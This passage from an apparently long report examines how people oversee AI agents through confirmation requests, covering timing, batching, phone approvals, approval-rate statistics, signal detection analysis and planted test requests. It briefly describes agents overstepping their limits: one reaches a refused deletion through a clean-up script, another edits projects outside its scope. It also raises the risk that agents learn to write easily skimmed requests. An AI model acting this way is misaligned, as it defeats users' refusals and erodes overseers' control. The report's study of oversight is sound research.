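Messages shown at any natural break did better than messages shown at any interruption. People who responded during a break also moved the mouse more slowly and less directly, which the researchers take as a sign that they were reading. But the message didn't stop anyone from working, so the experiment measured whether people noticed it. When an agent asks for confirmation, the danger is that people will approve the request carelessly. The scanner experiment is closer to that situation, though remembering digits is a crude substitute for office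 work.

Kuo, Chen and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern in *Developer Interaction Patterns with Proactive AI*, a field study in which an assistant offered 15 developers a total of 229 suggestions for improving their code over five working days. Developers took up 52% of the offers made just after a commit, when they had saved a finished piece of work. They took up 31% of the offers made after they had rejected an edit by the AI, and dismissed 62%. One developer said those offers felt "like advertisement".

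These suggestions were optional. The ones after a commit also differed in content, because they offered a review of the finished work, so timing may explain only part of the gap. The number of computers in use fell from 18 to 8 over the five days, which makes the daily figures less reliable.

A deletion can usually wait ten minutes. Jenkins and colleagues recommend delaying only messages that don't need immediate attention, and a request to delete old files qualifies because nothing happens to the files in the meantime. The agent could hold the deletion, continue with work that doesn't depend on the answer, and ask when the manager sends her email or opens the agent's window to check on progress. If waiting would cause a loss, as when an airfare expires at three, the agent should ask at once and mention the deadline.

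### Batches and phone requests

If several requests can wait, the agent can present them together. A programmer in Salerno's study complained that "every 10 seconds I have to click something," and batching the requests would turn many interruptions into one.

No one seems to have tested batching for agents directly. Zhou's results suggest a drawback, since people checked a few recent steps much faster than a whole run and found long lists of steps disorienting. People are also tempted to approve a whole batch at once, which can let a harmful item through with the harmless ones.

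Batches probably work best when every item raises the same question. The 12 files without copies make a good batch, because the manager can go down the list asking whether anyone still needs each one. A file deletion, a payment and an email to a client raise different questions, so they don't belong in one batch. Anything permanent should need its own answer, and an "approve all" button should not cover it. The agent also can't batch requests that depend on one another, because her answer to the first may change the second.

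An agent can send requests to a user's phone to reach her when she is away from her desk. But the phone may ring while she is walking to a meeting, and its screen is too small to show a folder of documents. Jenkins and colleagues cite a 2015 study by Patil and others, which found that people paid little attention to privacy notices that interrupted them on their phones. *Not Now* (Anderson, Vance and colleagues, 2015) proposed using a phone's motion sensor and location to judge when its owner is free to read a security message. No published experiment appears to have tested approving an agent's actions by phone.

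Until there is, a cautious product would let people do on their phones only what is safe to do in a hurry. The manager could use her phone to refuse, postpone, or tell the agent to archive the files, but she could approve a permanent deletion only at her computer. The phone also needs a stop button that the software enforces, which Summer Yue lacked.

### Coming back to a long session

A manager who starts the agent before lunch and returns at four has forgotten some of what she asked for and hasn't seen what the agent did. Many people work this way. In Salerno's survey, 40.2% of practitioners said they let agents run with little active monitoring, and 52.3% said they check the result at the end.

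A record of the session helps, and 57.9% of participants wanted a lasting log. But 42.1% said they sometimes skip or only partly read the agent's reasoning because they lack time, are tired or face too much information. One of Zhou's participants, confused by seeing only the final result, said, "I don't know which step to check."

Presenting an agent's actions better can help people find errors faster. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* (2026) tested a redesigned record of an agent's actions on 12 people and found a moderate improvement in speed, about two thirds of a standard deviation. A group of 12 is too small to estimate the improvement precisely.

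Under Zhou's formula, the person never goes back past the last point she verified, because she already knows that the earlier steps were right. A product could therefore store that point and open the record with "Since you last checked, at 12:10". Below that, the manager needs her original instruction, the changes she can still undo, and the decision she has to make. The software should also recheck the files before it asks. If Marta edited one of them at 3:00, the request that the agent prepared at 2:41 is out of date.

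An agent shouldn't treat silence as consent while the user is away. Yan's cancellation countdown, after which the agent goes ahead unless the user has cancelled, suits someone who is watching the screen. For someone at lunch, it is the same as not asking, so the countdown should start only after the user comes back.

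## What does a high approval rate show?

People who are at their desks when an agent asks for approval nearly always give it. In March 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Code's users accepted 93% of permission requests. By August the figure was 97%, which Anthropic took as a sign that many users click through by reflex. However, users rejected 39% of the plans that Claude Code presented for approval.

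Many actions never lead to a request. Anthropic reports that as of June 2026, 49.5% of active command-line users had written a rule pre-approving some shell commands, and that share was growing by about five percentage points every five weeks. It also reports that 5% allow any shell command and another 43% allow anything run through Python or a similar interpreter, which is nearly as broad, but doesn't make clear whether these are shares of all users or only of those with rules. A quarter of interactive sessions started with permission checks bypassed. OpenAI found that a "sizable minority" of its own staff let Codex run every command beginning with "python".

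The 97% therefore covers only the requests people are still shown. Someone who bypasses every check in effect approves everything, but she isn't counted in the figure. Someone who writes rules for routine commands sees a riskier mix of requests, so her approval rate could fall even if she is as careful as before. Anthropic doesn't say how it collected the two figures or whether they cover similar users, so the rise from 93% to 97% is weak evidence that people became less careful.

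### Reflex, good behaviour or sensible trust

A high approval rate may mean that users approve requests by reflex, that the agent rarely asks to do anything harmful, or that users have learned from experience which requests they can safely approve. All three could be true at once, since people can stop reading the requests of an agent that behaves well.

Anthropic's main evidence that users approve requests by reflex is that they reject plans more often. This does show that users are willing to say no. But a plan contains many decisions, and users often reject a plan just to ask for a change. If a plan had 16 separate parts and a user had a 3% chance of objecting to each, she would reject 39% of such plans (1 − 0.97¹⁶). So the same level of care could produce both rejection rates.

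Some signs suggest that harmful requests are rare. Anthropic had only 52 real cases of overreach on which to test its classifier, taken from sessions where an employee had refused an action or someone had flagged it later. At Gusto, a company that uses auto mode, the classifier blocked at least one action in about 10% of sessions, and some of those blocks were probably false alarms. Neither figure measures the share of requests that are harmful.

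An earlier Anthropic study suggests that a high approval rate can reflect sensible trust. According to The Decoder's *AI agents are thriving in software development but barely exist anywhere else*, new users let about 20% of sessions run with full automatic approval, and experienced users did so more often. *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026), as reprinted in The Greek Courier, reports that experienced users also interrupted the agent more, in around 9% of turns compared with 5% for new users. Anthropic concludes that people move from approving each step to watching and stepping in. That is plausible, but experienced users also let the agent work for longer at a time, so they have more time to interrupt in each turn.

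### Why 97% fits a careful and a careless reviewer

Suppose two people each answer 1,000 requests, of which 5 are harmful. The numbers are invented.

| | Careful reviewer | Careless reviewer |
|---|---|---|
| Harmful requests approved | 0 of 5 | 5 of 5 |
| Harmless requests approved | 970 of 995 | 965 of 995 |
| All requests approved | 97.0% | 97.0% |

The careful reviewer refused every harmful request and 25 harmless ones that she wanted done differently. The careless reviewer approved every harmful request and refused 30 harmless ones, perhaps because he pressed the wrong key or wanted the agent to pause.

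If *p* is the share of requests that are harmful, *u* the unsafe approval rate and *l* the legitimate approval rate, the overall approval rate is

*p* × *u* + (1 − *p*) × *l*

When *p* is 0.5%, catching every harmful request instead of none changes the overall approval rate by only half a percentage point. That rate therefore mostly measures how often people refuse harmless requests.

The approval rate does limit how many harmful requests users could have refused. They refused 3% of all requests, so if more than 3% were harmful, they must have approved some harmful ones. If 5% were harmful, they approved at least two in five of those.

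### Sensitivity and readiness to refuse

Reviewers can differ in how well they tell harmful requests from harmless ones, and in how readily they refuse when unsure. Signal detection theory measures these separately. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* (2026) gives the standard formulas for people who check AI-assisted work. For confirmation requests, let *H* be the share of harmful requests that a person refuses (hits) and *F* the share of harmless requests that she refuses (false alarms). Then

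*d′* = *z*(*H*) − *z*(*F*)

*c* = −½ × [*z*(*H*) + *z*(*F*)]

The function *z* turns a share into a position on the normal curve, so 50% becomes 0, 84% becomes about 1 and 16% becomes about −1. In this model, every request arouses some suspicion, and harmful ones arouse more on average. Sensitivity, *d′*, is the gap between the two averages in standard deviations, and is zero for someone who can't tell the two kinds apart. The person refuses when her suspicion passes a threshold. The bias, *c*, is how far that threshold lies above the midpoint between the averages, so it is positive when she leans towards approving and lower the more readily she refuses.

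Refusal rates of 0% or 100% would make *z* infinite, so the usual correction adds half a refusal to each count of refusals and one request to each total. The careful reviewer then has a sensitivity of 3.3 and the careless one 0.5, although both approved 97% of requests. The careless reviewer's true sensitivity is no better than zero, and he scores 0.5 only because five harmful requests are too few for a good estimate.

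The same formulas apply to the volunteers who judged requests in the experiment by Hossain and colleagues.

| Interface | Harmful refused (*H*) | Harmless refused (*F*) | Sensitivity (*d′*) | Bias (*c*) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Conventional request | 54 of 120 | 10 of 120 | 1.26 | 0.75 |
| Exact arguments | 68 of 120 | 12 of 120 | 1.45 | 0.56 |
| Full log | 81 of 120 | 15 of 120 | 1.60 | 0.35 |
| Consequence statement | 91 of 120 | 17 of 120 | 1.77 | 0.19 |

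People were better at telling harmful requests from harmless ones with the consequence statement than with the conventional request, but they were also readier to refuse. With the consequence statement, they refused 17 of the 120 harmless requests and 76% of the harmful ones, up from 45% of the harmful ones with the conventional request. If they had refused the same number of harmless requests but been no better at telling the two kinds apart, they would have refused about 57% of the harmful ones, so greater readiness to refuse can't explain the whole improvement.

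These figures pool the answers of 20 people per interface, who may have had very different thresholds. Treating every answer as independent overstates the precision, and even then the rise of 0.52 in sensitivity has a 95% margin of error of about 0.54.

### When harm is rare

Half of the requests in that experiment were harmful, but people behave differently when the things they are looking for are rare, as threats are for airport staff who search X-ray images of baggage. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* reviews experiments in which people found a smaller share of the targets when 2% of images contained one than when 50% did. They also raised fewer false alarms and decided faster that no target was there. According to *XRIndex*, rarity seems to change how much evidence people need before they report a target, but not how well they can tell targets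 from other items.

If that also holds for agents, a better request will still help, but people will catch fewer harmful actions than the experiment suggests. Suppose people could tell harmful actions from harmless ones as well as Hossain's volunteers did, but refused only 3% of harmless requests, in line with Claude Code's overall rejection rate. They would then catch 27% of harmful actions with the conventional request and 46% with the consequence statement, compared with 45% and 76% in the experiment.

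Becoming less ready to refuse isn't always a mistake. *Measuring the Human Contribution When AI Is Allowed* also gives a formula for the best threshold. If correct answers earn nothing extra, it reduces to

*β* = (1 − *p*) / *p* × *C* / *H*ₐ

where *C* is the cost of refusing a harmless action and *H*ₐ the cost of approving a harmful one. The person should refuse when a request like this is more than *β* times as likely to come from a harmful action as from a harmless one. In terms of bias, the best *c* is ln(*β*) / *d′*.

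Suppose one request in 200 is harmful, a wrong refusal wastes a minute, and the manager has a sensitivity of 1.77.

| Cost of a wrong approval | Best bias (*c*) | Harmless requests refused | Harmful requests refused |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10 minutes | 1.69 | 0.5% | 21% |
| 12 hours | −0.73 | 44% | 95% |

A sensible person approves almost every request, including most of the harmful ones, when a mistake would do little damage. If a mistake could do serious damage, her refusals include nearly half of the harmless requests, because asking the agent to explain itself takes only a minute.

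Comparing refusal rates at different stakes could help tell sensible trust from reflex. Refusals should rise steeply with the stakes if people trust the agent sensibly, but stay about the same if they click by reflex. Anthropic publishes one rejection rate for all permission requests, but it could report separate rates for reading a file, running a test and deleting files that have no other copy. The paid testers who missed most of the clearly dangerous commands seem more like people clicking by reflex, though they had nothing of their own to lose.

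Response times could help too. Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026), in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop*, suggest checking whether people take longer over more complex actions and whether they ask for more information when the stakes rise. If the manager spends the same two seconds on a test run as on 214 deletions, she is probably not reading either request.

### What practitioners say about their approvals

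Salerno and colleagues interviewed 18 software practitioners between June and August 2026 and then surveyed 115 others, of whom 107 answered the questions about permissions. Respondents could choose several answers.

| How they handle requests | Share |
|---|---|
| Read them carefully | 47.7% |
| Skim them | 33.6% |
| Check the file named in the request | 31.8% |
| Check the command or title | 25.2% |
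| Approve by default | 20.6% |

A third said they had become less careful over time. One interviewee worried about permissions at first, but then noticed that "it's asking for similar permissions. So after that, I stopped caring". Others blamed deadlines, including one who said they often approved without much thought when rushing to finish something.

The survey also supports the idea of sensible trust. Of the respondents, 76.6% said they look more closely at requests to write, delete or gain extra privileges, and 63.6% said the same of unexpected requests. Almost all (98.1%) were more willing to allow read-only access to files, while 23.4% said they would never let an agent delete anything. If Claude Code's users are similar, they should be rejecting far more than 3% of deletion requests. Anthropic could check whether they do.

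People who volunteer for a survey about permissions may care about them more than most, and people tend to overstate how careful they are. Still, the answers suggest that one explanation is unlikely to cover everyone, or even the same person both when they have time and when they are rushing to meet a deadline.

Salerno and colleagues warn designers not to treat repeated approvals as a lasting preference. Mitchell and colleagues describe a worse possibility. If developers train the agent on such approvals, it could learn to write confident, easily skimmed requests, because tired people approve those.

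### Refusing an action or an approach

A refusal can be as hard to interpret as an approval. Agents are built to look for another way to do a task when a user refuses an action, and often the user wants them to. But the user may have meant to rule out the whole approach. Salerno and colleagues give the example of a user who stops an agent from reading a password file. The user may object only to opening that file, or may not want the agent to do anything that needs the password.

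Suppose the manager refuses to let the agent delete the 214 files. The agent then asks to run a clean-up script, and she approves it without realising that it deletes the same files. The log shows one refusal and one approval, an approval rate of 50%, even though the files were deleted. To measure whether refusals work, a company would have to check what happened to the files as well as count the answers. The product could also offer two ways to refuse, such as "Don't run this command" and "Don't delete these files by any method".

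An approval can also cover more than the user intended. One interviewee gave an agent access to a whole workspace so it could change a single project, and the agent changed other projects too. That approval would still count as a success in an approval rate.

### Confidence is a poor guide

Users' own reports don't reliably show whether they checked properly, because people who miss an error often feel sure of themselves. *Overseeing Agents Without Constant Oversight* measured both how well people judged an agent's answers and how sure they were. It also found that people spotted errors faster with a redesigned record of the agent's steps, which listed the task's requirements and the agent's assumptions and linked each to the evidence.

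| | Ordinary record | Redesigned record |
|---|---|---|
| Time to find an error | 271 seconds | 230 seconds |
| Correct judgements | 72.9% | 77.1% |
| Confidence when accepting a wrong answer (1 to 7) | 3.64 | 4.82 |

With the redesigned record, people made only two more correct judgements out of 48, and they were more confident when they accepted a wrong answer. The researchers suspect that the green check marks beside completed requirements raised this confidence. The marks were based on the agent's reasoning, so a requirement that the agent had wrongly counted as met also got one. The study had only 12 participants, so the size of the effect is very uncertain. A confirmation request could easily mislead people in the same way. A check mark beside "202 files have an identical copy" would reassure the manager even if the comparison had failed.

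*Looks Fine to Me* (Dissanayake, Weerasinghe and colleagues, 2026) found the same overconfidence among 36 people who used a coding agent. In some tasks, the agent's code contained a defect that the automatic checks didn't catch. People missed 43 of 71 such defects, and in 34 of those cases they rated their confidence at 4 or 5 out of 5.

How long people took was more informative. They spent an average of 10.8 minutes on tasks where they dealt with the hidden defect and 5.8 minutes on tasks where they missed it, though some of the extra time must have gone into fixing the code. When they dealt with the defect, they also spent more of their time not typing, perhaps because they were reading. A product that treats clicks and keystrokes as signs of attention could therefore rate careful reviewers as less attentive than careless ones.

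A visible failure made people more alert, but perhaps only briefly. People caught 12 of 24 hidden defects that came straight after a task in which the checks had failed, but 1 of 11 when one correct task came in between. Those 11 tasks came from only six people, so the drop may be smaller than it looks.

### Planting harmless tests

The most direct way to measure attention is to show people a request that looks dangerous but would have no effect if approved, and see whether they refuse it. Anthropic did this once, in its experiment with paid testers. Mitchell and colleagues propose routinely planting known errors and giving people who miss them a break, a different task or more training.

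Airports already do this. Their X-ray machines sometimes add a stored image of a gun, knife or bomb to the picture of a real bag, then tell the screener whether he or she caught it. Screeners at one European airport caught 88% of these images, according to *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?* (Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger, 2022). At many airports, screeners who fall below a minimum rate must retrain and pass a test before returning to work.

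The planted images are also meant to improve screeners' performance. Real bombs are so rare that without them screeners would almost never see a bomb or find out how well they were doing. If planted requests likewise made users more willing to refuse, they would offset some of the effect of rarity. But the results would then come from people who know that tests happen, and would be a weaker guide to how people behave when a product has no such tests.

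A planted test works only if it looks real. Riz à Porta and colleagues asked 51 screeners to rate 600 of the planted images, and 34% had visible flaws or showed an unlikely scene, such as a gun lying on top of a small purse. The share was 8% for items the system had added to a bag and 65% for items it had added to loose things in a tray. Screeners might learn to look for the flaws instead of the weapons. An agent's user could likewise learn to spot commands unrelated to her task and still miss overreach that arises from the task itself.

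The test also requires the product to deceive its users. The manager must be able to trust a request that says 214 files are about to disappear. If she has seen several false requests, she may assume the next one is also a test and approve it to see what happens. The product can limit the damage by telling people in advance that it runs tests, revealing each test as soon as they answer, and never letting a planted action run. It should also count approving a test as a miss, so that she gains nothing by guessing that a request is only a test.

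Mitchell and colleagues acknowledge that such monitoring is a form of workplace surveillance, and that employers could use the results to judge staff. People who know their score matters may also refuse anything slightly odd, which would raise their score but block useful work. Companies would therefore also need to track how often people refuse harmless requests.

Individual scores would be unreliable anyway. If the manager saw one planted request a week and refused eight of the first ten, her true refusal rate could plausibly be anywhere from 49% to 94%. If a thousand users each saw one planted request, the company could estimate how well its requests work to within about three percentage points, without keeping anyone's name.
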